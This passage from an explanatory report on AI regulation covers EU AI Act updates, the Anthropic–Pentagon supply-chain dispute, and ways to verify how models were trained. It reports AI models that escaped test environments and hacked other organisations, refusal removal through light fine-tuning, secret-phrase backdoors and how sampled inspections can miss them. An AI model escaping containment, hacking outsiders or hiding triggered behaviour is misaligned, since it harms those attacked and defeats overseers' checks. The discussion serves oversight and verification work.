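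Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly.

The amending law leaves unclear whether retraining changes a system's design. If retraining doesn't change the design, a vendor could launch its hiring model in November 2027 and retrain it every month for years without assessing it under the Act. There would also be no approved plan to check those updates against. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer.

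### A second law for medical devices

An AI medical device must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which doesn't provide for planned changes in the same way. An update may count as a "significant change" under that law and require a new conformity assessment. Many manufacturers therefore keep the model static once it is on sale, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026).

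In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would introduce predetermined change control plans like those in the United States. Parliament was still working on amendments in August 2026, so manufacturers can't use these plans in the EU yet.

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but expect them to solve only part of the problem. The plans cover only changes that the manufacturer anticipates, so they would not suit a diagnostic model that learns continually from new patients in ways nobody specified, or an agent that consults a medical database whose contents keep changing. US experience also suggests that the flexibility of a plan depends on what the regulator will accept.

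The Commission also wanted to stop most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to medical devices. Parliament and the member states rejected this in the July 2026 amendments and instead told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it can limit particular duties because the product law protects people at least as well. Until then, a manufacturer has to prepare for two tests of the same update, which may pass one and fail the other.

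### How much change can a plan allow?

The main criticism of Article 43(4) is that the Act doesn't define how much a system may change under a plan. If the hiring vendor had allowed a gap of 10 points between men and women instead of 5, its April version would have been a planned change. The vendor would still have had to show that a 10-point gap meets the Act's requirements, but the Act gives no figure for an acceptable gap. CERRE describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for providers, because it determines how many later updates need a new assessment.

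Standards and guidance are expected to supply the missing detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. By 2 September 2027 the Commission must also publish guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale, including a template for the monitoring plan.

CERRE suggests that the guidelines list typical changes that do and don't require a new assessment. Its own classification covers changes to prompts, tools, filters and human oversight as well as retraining, so a provider could not treat an update as minor just because the weights stayed the same. CERRE recommends numerical thresholds where feasible, but warns that rigid criteria could soon become outdated.

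Such guidance could settle whether replacing the language model inside a hiring tool is a substantial modification. It is less likely to set pass marks, because the acceptable error rate for a hiring tool has little bearing on the rate for a brain scanner. Providers will probably continue to choose the pass marks for most systems. Having an outside reviewer check the plan would help more than a longer list of examples, but the Act requires this only for some systems.

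CERRE also argues against reading "substantial" so broadly that companies avoid improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. But CERRE raises the possibility of periodic reviews of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, which would make the rule stricter. These reviews would catch bio-creep when a plan compares each version only with the previous one.

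Even a review of this kind could miss harm caused by interactions between systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses those estimates to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its model within its plan and improves its accuracy for older patients. Because the risk scores now mean something slightly different, the unchanged ward system may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Neither provider has made a substantial modification, and the hospital may be the only party able to notice the problem.

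### When a company changes somebody else's model

The substantial modification test compares a system with the version that passed its assessment. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no such version, because the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for it. Its provider instead has continuing duties, such as documenting the model and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing *systemic risks*. The examples of these risks in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include loss of control and help with cyberattacks.

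A company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the result if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

The computing power used to modify a model doesn't reliably indicate some of the changes that matter most. Guo and colleagues removed most of a small Llama model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples, which would fall far below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the modification had significantly changed the model's risk, since the threshold is only indicative.

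Companies that modify a model only for internal use are generally exempt from the duties of a model provider. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, if its use affects people's rights, or if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others. CERRE notes that a back-office model can lose the exemption when a customer service comes to depend on it.

A company can also take on the duties for high-risk systems without changing the model. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool that filters job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if its personnel staff only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs. An agent that plans its own steps might start comparing candidates during a broader task, even though no one decided to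 use it for hiring.

The company that builds such a system needs its supplier's help to comply, and the Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and access the supplier will provide. But some suppliers, especially outside the EU, may not cooperate. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) therefore advises buyers to make the documentation a condition of purchase.

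### Enforcement and the research exemption

Although the rules for high-risk systems were delayed, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can also be fined for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Before these powers took effect, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share in June.

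The Commission therefore doesn't have to rely on a developer's own test results. But a developer needs no approval before it releases an update, so the Commission may not examine a new version until people are already using it.

The first major test of these powers concerns models that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission's first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

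Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear which rule applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

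Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. A developer that meant to keep its model in a simulation was not running such a trial. But the organisations the models hacked were real, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies' argument would also be weaker for any model already on sale when the test took place, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before release.

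The outcome will affect ordinary updates too. Developers often try a new version on some of their users, show it privately to selected customers or put it on a public site where people compare models. If all of this counts as exempt testing, thousands of people could be using a new version before the Act applies to it. But if no exemption applies, even a small trial could trigger all the Act's duties, and developers might test less before release.

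Article 60 of the Act lets providers test high-risk systems on real people before release if they register the test, follow a written plan, obtain the participants' informed consent and accept supervision by the authorities. The Act has no such intermediate option for general-purpose models, so the Commission and the courts have to decide whether each kind of test is exempt or subject to the full rules.

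## Military systems: whether the state or the supplier sets the limits

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI that a state uses only for military, defence or national security purposes. In that field the state writes the rules, buys the system and operates it, but a private supplier often knows the system best and has its own usage rules. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, went to court after disagreeing about how the armed forces could use it.

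### Six kinds of control

A state has *decision sovereignty* if it keeps authority over a decision that AI supports, even when the AI comes from a supplier. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, divide this authority into six parts:

| Kind of control | What the state decides |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which military actions |
| Routing | Which model gets a task, and what happens if that model fails |
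| Version | When to upgrade, replace a model or return to an earlier version |
| Constraint | What the system refuses to do, and when it must refer a case upwards |
| Audit | What the system records and who can review it |
| Action | Who gives final approval |

A supplier can weaken this control without intending harm. It may build refusals into the model, change the model's behaviour in an update, or gain bargaining power because it could withdraw the service. It may be the only party that can explain why the model refused a request. Officers may also gradually adjust their expectations to what the model will and won't do.

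Wei and Shu present an argument but no experiments. They also keep secret the internal workings of their proposed design, the "Energetic Paradigm", which shares its name with Shu's institute. Readers can therefore judge the requirements, but not whether the design would meet them.

### A shorter list for the commander

Suppose a brigade's staff use a supplier's model to read surveillance reports and draft possible responses. When a rocket launcher appears beside a village, the version installed in May lists six options, including jamming, waiting until the launcher moves, and an air strike. The supplier then trains a more cautious version, which in June lists four options for the same situation, without the air strike.

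The commander still approves every action and can reject the whole list, but under time pressure will probably choose from it. Nobody has changed the commander's orders or legal powers. An update could just as easily do the opposite and put the strike at the top, with the most persuasive reasons. The Santander researchers described this selection power, but here one supplier's update can affect every unit that uses the model.

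Wei and Shu therefore consider "human in the loop" too weak a safeguard. They want staff to be able to override an output without disrupting the work, and to see which model, version, data and rules produced it. They also want serious or ambiguous cases to go to a higher level automatically, and no output to be able to start a military action by itself.

The commander would learn from a version number that the model had changed, but not that two options had disappeared. Staff could find the missing options by running both versions on the same 200 old reports before the switch and comparing the lists. Officers would have to write some lists themselves to find options that both versions leave out.

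### A layer that belongs to the state

In Wei and Shu's design, the supplier's model produces analysis but never issues commands. State-run software checks the analysis against the state's own rules, then either uses it, queries another model or refers the case to a more senior reviewer. An authorised person then decides whether to act. The software logs each step so investigators can trace a decision and staff can restore an earlier version. The buyer's test is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

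This would give a state real protection against a bad update, but the layer can't make a model answer a request it has learned to refuse. It can only send the request to a different model, which doesn't help if every capable model refuses too. Replacing a model also means retesting the layer's rules, because a confidence score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing for both models, as with the recalibrated risk scores in CERRE's hospital example.

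### The two uses that Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a largely undisputed sequence of events. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

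In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

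Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The department issued the formal designation on 3 March. A day later its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

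The government objected mainly to a private company having a say in military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over them. Michael said Anthropic had told the department in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

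Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei presented the limits as based on the company's knowledge of how its models fail. He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

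### From a kill switch to the next version

On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the model is on the department's systems. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before approving it for use. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

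In his next statement, a week later, Michael dropped the claim about interference during operations and discussed only updates. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

The department therefore already had much of the control Wei and Shu recommend. It decided whether to install a new version, and only the department and its contractors could see how staff used the model. But Anthropic decided what each new model would learn to refuse. Some of the supplier powers Wei and Shu describe, such as changing a model without the customer's agreement, mainly apply when the supplier runs the model as a service.

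The government's worry about updates is reasonable, because testing can miss a rare fault. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A 95% chance of finding the fault would require roughly 30,000 prompts, and even that wouldn't reveal behaviour deliberately tied to a secret phrase. But this risk exists with any supplier's model. It is a reason to test every new version more thoroughly and keep the previous one available.

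The evidence also shows that Anthropic's own limits were weak, because the two prohibitions existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The version of Claude for national security users records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't read them. Only the department, whose conduct the prohibitions were meant to restrict, could check whether they were followed.

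### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. The outcomes were opposite:

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
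| Effect of openly stated usage limits | Don't make a supplier an adversary | Can count as manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The government acted over a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why testing before deployment would be insufficient. She also criticised the department's risk assessment, which its own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to carry out. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The department never explained why it couldn't simply stop buying Claude, which Anthropic agreed it was free to do.

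The D.C. Circuit gave the department more latitude. Two of its three judges held that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Refusing updates would therefore not have solved the problem for long. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

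On free speech, the majority pointed out that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years without any adverse action from the department, which acted only when the negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that the majority's logic makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The ruling matters beyond Anthropic because a replacement supplier now knows that refusing a contract term can lead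 the department to treat it as a risk.

The label under the 2018 law remains in place. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

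### When a weapon's software changes

Without Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, the law and the department's own policy would govern its use of Claude in weapons. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires that they allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, the appropriate level depends on the situation.

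Testers must retest a weapon's software whenever it changes after its initial operational tests. They first run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check that the change hasn't damaged critical safety features. If the software can now operate in a new way, they must also test that behaviour. The Congressional Research Service says in its *Defense Primer* on these weapons that this requirement covers changes caused by machine learning.

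Under this rule, a drone that adjusts its target recognition after every flight would need new tests before each mission. In practice, its operators would have to collect the data, retrain the model elsewhere and release a tested version, much as makers update locked medical devices. The directive sets no general pass mark, so testers have to decide how much worse the drone may become at telling a truck from an ambulance.

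The military services are responsible for testing the weapons they develop, and the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests for major programmes. Senior officials must also review and approve some autonomous weapons, once before development and again before use. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets can require another review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review if there is an urgent military need.

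These testers can be independent of a weapon's supplier and even of the engineers who built it, but they all answer to the same secretary, who can also change the directive. The directive covers weapons but not every system that influences their use. It probably would not cover the model that shortened the commander's list, because that model only drafts options for people to consider.

### What governments have agreed in Geneva

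An international treaty could limit a state in a way its own directive can't. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

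Some earlier proposals to the Geneva talks do address learning. A 2022 Chinese working paper lists five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. One is the ability to learn from the environment and expand their functions beyond what people expected. Another is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover few weapons that an army would want, and it would still allow a drone with an off switch to keep learning.

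In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a broader rule that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would often cover a weapon that changes after its last test, even if someone can switch it off. But somebody would have to judge each version, and armies are unlikely to show rivals the software inside their weapons.

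### What each side leaves unchecked

The strongest argument for state control is accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. AFPI, a policy institute that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case, argues that a company can decline military business but shouldn't keep a "private veto" once it is embedded in military systems. Commanders also need to know before an operation what their tools will do, because a disagreement over what a contract means could get people killed if it arises during the operation.

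But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where the law is out of date, and the department's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. People under secret surveillance may never learn enough to complain to a court. Wei and Shu's state-run layer wouldn't help them either, because the state would write the layer's rules and keep its logs.

The case for supplier limits rests partly on technical knowledge. Anthropic has seen how Claude fails in training and testing, and a customer may not discover the same failures until they cause harm. This supports the ban on lethal autonomous warfare better than the ban on mass surveillance. If the objection to autonomous warfare is that Claude makes too many mistakes, it could be met by a later version that passes a sufficiently demanding test. The objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as the model improves, because a better model can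 be used to watch more people. Banning such surveillance is a judgement about what a state should be allowed to do, and training AI models gives a company no special authority to make it.

A supplier's refusal can still act as a check while lawmakers catch up, but only as long as the supplier can sustain it and competitors refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

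Congress could limit domestic surveillance by law, and neither the department nor a supplier could remove that limit by contract. Someone with a security clearance and no role in the surveillance would still have to read the logs, and check them again each time a new model made more kinds of surveillance possible.

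## Proving to an outsider how a model was trained

The US defence department could test each new version of Claude before installing it, but only Anthropic knew how it had trained that version. Most customers and regulators are in the same position. If a developer says that it used only approved data, or that it clamped the weights to their certified ranges after every training step, an outsider normally cannot check the claim.

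An outsider can check a developer's claim about how a model was trained in three main ways. An inspector can repeat part of the training, the developer can supply a mathematical proof that it computed the steps correctly, or the chips can produce a record of which program they ran.

### Repeating random parts of the run

Training is a long calculation, so anyone with the starting weights, the data, the settings and enough chips can repeat it. But a complete repeat would need as much computing power as the original run, and developers don't want to hand over their data and weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore proposed repeating only selected segments. The procedure works roughly like this:

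1. The developer declares the training code, the settings and the order of the data. During training it saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. *OVIG* (2026) also includes any running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume from that point.
2. The developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the checkpoints and publishes it. Changing any checkpoint later would change the fingerprint.
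3. The inspector draws segments at random. In *SciCheck* (2026), the random numbers come into existence only after the developer has published the fingerprint, so the developer can't prepare just the segments that the inspector will check.
4. For each chosen segment, the inspector loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has 10,000 segments of ten steps each, and 1% of the segments are false. If the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

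$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

The inspector repeats only 3% of the training. The same 300 checks would work about as well on a run ten times as long if 1% of it was false.

But 1% of this run is 1,000 steps, and a developer can do a lot of damage with fewer. Guo and colleagues removed most of a small model's refusals with 100 examples. At ten examples per step, those would fit into a single segment, and 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to repeat 95% of the run. Random checks are therefore good at catching a developer who invented or skipped a large part of the training, but bad at catching a short secret addition. An inspector can improve the odds by also repeating suspicious segments. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) looks for unusual jumps in the weights and in the model's error on held-out data.

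Shorter segments take less computing to repeat, but they require more checkpoints. If a model has 13 billion parameters and each takes 12 bytes (for its value and two running averages), one checkpoint is 156 gigabytes and 10,000 are about 1.6 petabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by waiting until the end of each *epoch*, or pass through the training data, and then randomly choosing which segments to repeat. The developer can then delete the checkpoints it no longer needs. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so their developers would need to have segments chosen more than once per epoch.

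### Why an honest repeat doesn't match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a chip that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost in the rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between types of chip and even between runs. Each small difference then affects the next training step.

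An inspector therefore has to allow some deviation. *SciCheck* compares it with how far the weights moved during the segment:

$$e=\frac{\lVert W'-W_{\text{end}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{end}}-W_{\text{start}}\rVert},$$

where $W'$ is the inspector's result and the other two are the developer's checkpoints. With too low a limit on $e$, honest developers fail the check. With too high a limit, dishonest ones have room to alter the training. At a limit of 2%, a developer that used the whole allowance in the same direction in all 10,000 segments could shift the weights by as much as 200 ordinary segments do. This is a worst case, but it resembles bio-creep.

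A developer can avoid most of this problem by using software that fixes the order of the arithmetic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions this as a way to make computations reproducible. The inspector would still need to see the weights and the data.

### Proofs that keep the data and weights secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a training step, the statement is that applying the declared rule to the old weights and a batch of data produces the new weights. The developer first publishes fingerprints of the weights and data, which commit it to particular values without disclosing them. It then expresses the whole step as equations between whole numbers and proves that its secret values satisfy all of them.

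Most of these equations describe matrix multiplication, which consists of sums of products. With a protocol called *sumcheck*, a verifier can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. In every round, the developer must answer a random challenge. A wrong sum can pass only if a challenge happens to be one of a few values out of roughly $2^{254}$. For other operations, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

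Kaizen was an early system that could prove to an outsider how a deep neural network was trained. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images per training step. Each step took 22 minutes to prove, although *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives 15 minutes. Kaizen merges the proof of each step with the proofs of all earlier ones, so an inspector can check a run of any length in about a tenth of a second.

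Newer systems can handle much larger models, but only for a restricted kind of training. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved fine-tuning steps on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but they trained only a small LoRA add-on, with a single text per step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter proof times, also for LoRA, but Xia and colleagues could not find what model size it used, so the two are hard to compare.

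Xia and colleagues also ran zkLoRA (Wang worked on both studies). Proving one step on a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds with a text of 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Verification took 14% to 31% as long as proving, which would be 46 to 101 seconds for this step, far more than the few seconds reported in the original paper.

| System | What the proof covers | Proof time per step | Verification time | Proof time for 100,000 steps |
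|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | All 10 million weights | 22 minutes | 0.1 seconds for the whole run | 4.2 years |
| zkLoRA, original paper | Add-on to a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step | 141 to 289 days |
| zkLoRA, Xia and colleagues | Add-on to a model with 13 billion parameters, long text | 327 seconds | 46 to 101 seconds per step | 378 days |
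| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Add-on, model size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds | 0.2 seconds for the whole run | 19 to 36 days |

The last column assumes that the developer proves one step at a time. With saved checkpoints, it could prove many steps at once, so the total computing matters more than the waiting time. At an assumed $2 per hour for a graphics processor (GPU), 289 days of zkLoRA proofs would cost about $14,000. Liao and colleagues also report that computing the fingerprints takes up to 554 seconds. If the developer has to repeat this at every step, the cost rises to about $45,000. It could be many times higher with ordinary batches, which contain more than one text.

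A company could afford these proofs for a small but sensitive fine-tuning job, but probably not for training a frontier model. According to Xia and colleagues, a zkLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covers. If the same ratio applied to the cost of a $100 million training run, the proofs would cost $100 billion.

Part of the reason is that AI chips work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. A proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up 2.9 terabytes, so the program has to process the network one layer at a time.

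These proofs also cover a rounded version of the calculation, as Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*. Their protocol bounds the distance from the exact result, even though both sides round their numbers. The advance is theoretical, and how much computation it would need for a large model is still unknown.

Proving only a random sample of the training steps takes less computation than proving them all. VeriML, an older system, did this for simple models. The developer committed to every intermediate state and then proved only the steps that the inspector drew. At zkLoRA's proof time for the slowest model, proving 300 steps would take about 21 hours on one GPU, not counting the fingerprints. The inspector would not see the data or the weights, but sampling would be no better at catching a short secret addition than it is when the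 inspector reruns the sampled steps.

### Chips that report what they run

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's operator can't read or change. Cloud companies use these processors to reassure customers who have confidential data. They could also support inspections through *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a report of what software it has loaded.

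When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed training program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases its encryption keys only after this check. Because the signed fingerprint covers the software at launch, the agreed program would itself have to record which data it used and which weights it produced.

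This adds far less overhead than a mathematical proof. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed a language model's text generation by 4% to 8%, and the slowdown shrank as batches and inputs grew. Training might slow down more, because its chips exchange data constantly. The H100 doesn't protect the direct links between GPUs, so secure traffic must take a slower route through the main processor. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links.

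This method is fast, but the inspector must trust the makers of the GPU and the main processor, their internal software and the way they protect their keys. Confidential computing normally protects a customer from whoever runs the data centre, but here the developer being inspected may own the chips and keep them in its own building. An owner determined to cheat would have time and physical access to the chips, and the H100's main memory isn't encrypted. Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors might also have to rely on signatures from American chipmakers.

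A chip could enforce a limit as well as report on training, for instance by blocking any training program that lacks a valid licence. Such designs are still proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes built-in chip security among six ways for states to check compliance, but says many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. It also warns that they need safeguards against abuse, since whoever controls the licences would have great power over other people's computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that even a simpler feature, chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, was one to five years away.

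Engineers have started building pilot verification systems with existing chips. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is putting devices that copy network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips, so that an inspector can repeat some of the computations. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

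### Training that nobody declares

A developer could keep a perfect log of one training run and carry out another in secret. None of these methods would reveal the second run unless the inspector also accounted for the chips used for it.

One approach is to measure how much electricity the chips draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around a GPU's power cable and trained a program to recognise idling and *inference*, the ordinary use of a finished model. The program raised an alarm whenever the current matched neither. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

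That false alarm rate is low for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, and the inspector would need a second check to sort through them. The method also depends on the operator running only permitted work while Kimpson's program learns what is normal. If the operator secretly trained a model during that period, the program could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. The current can indicate that training is taking place, but it doesn't identify the data or the rules.

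### A correct step can still produce a harmful model

All of this is *proof of procedure*, which is evidence that the developer followed the declared steps. It differs from *proof of behaviour*, which is evidence about what the resulting model does. The 100 examples that Guo and colleagues used were harmless, so an inspector could have repeated every training step, or verified a perfect proof of each one, and still approved a model that complied with most harmful requests.

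A certified weight range is one proof of behaviour. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which examines only the finished model and not the training steps. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. The auditor could use this to measure general ability, a difference between two groups of people, or refusals of harmful requests.

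The time needed for a proof depends on the size of the test, not the length of the training. For one text of 512 tokens, the proof took 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model, and the auditor could check it in less than half a second. A test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU. These times include only the main operations, so a complete proof would take longer. The developer also sees the texts, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version.

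A model can score well on 1,000 texts and still have a fault that appears only after a secret phrase. Proof of procedure can help, because it ties the model to a fixed set of training data that someone can search for suspicious examples. But a zero-knowledge proof hides that data, so the inspector would also need either a proof about the data's contents or a trusted person who is allowed to read it.

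Both kinds of proof apply to particular weights, so users also need to know that the model answering them has those weights. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove which model produced an answer. Generating the proof currently takes 70 to 95 times as much computing power as generating the answer, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve wouldn't prevent a decline like Claude Code's in spring 2026, which had nothing to do with the weights.

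### Who would write the rules and who would inspect

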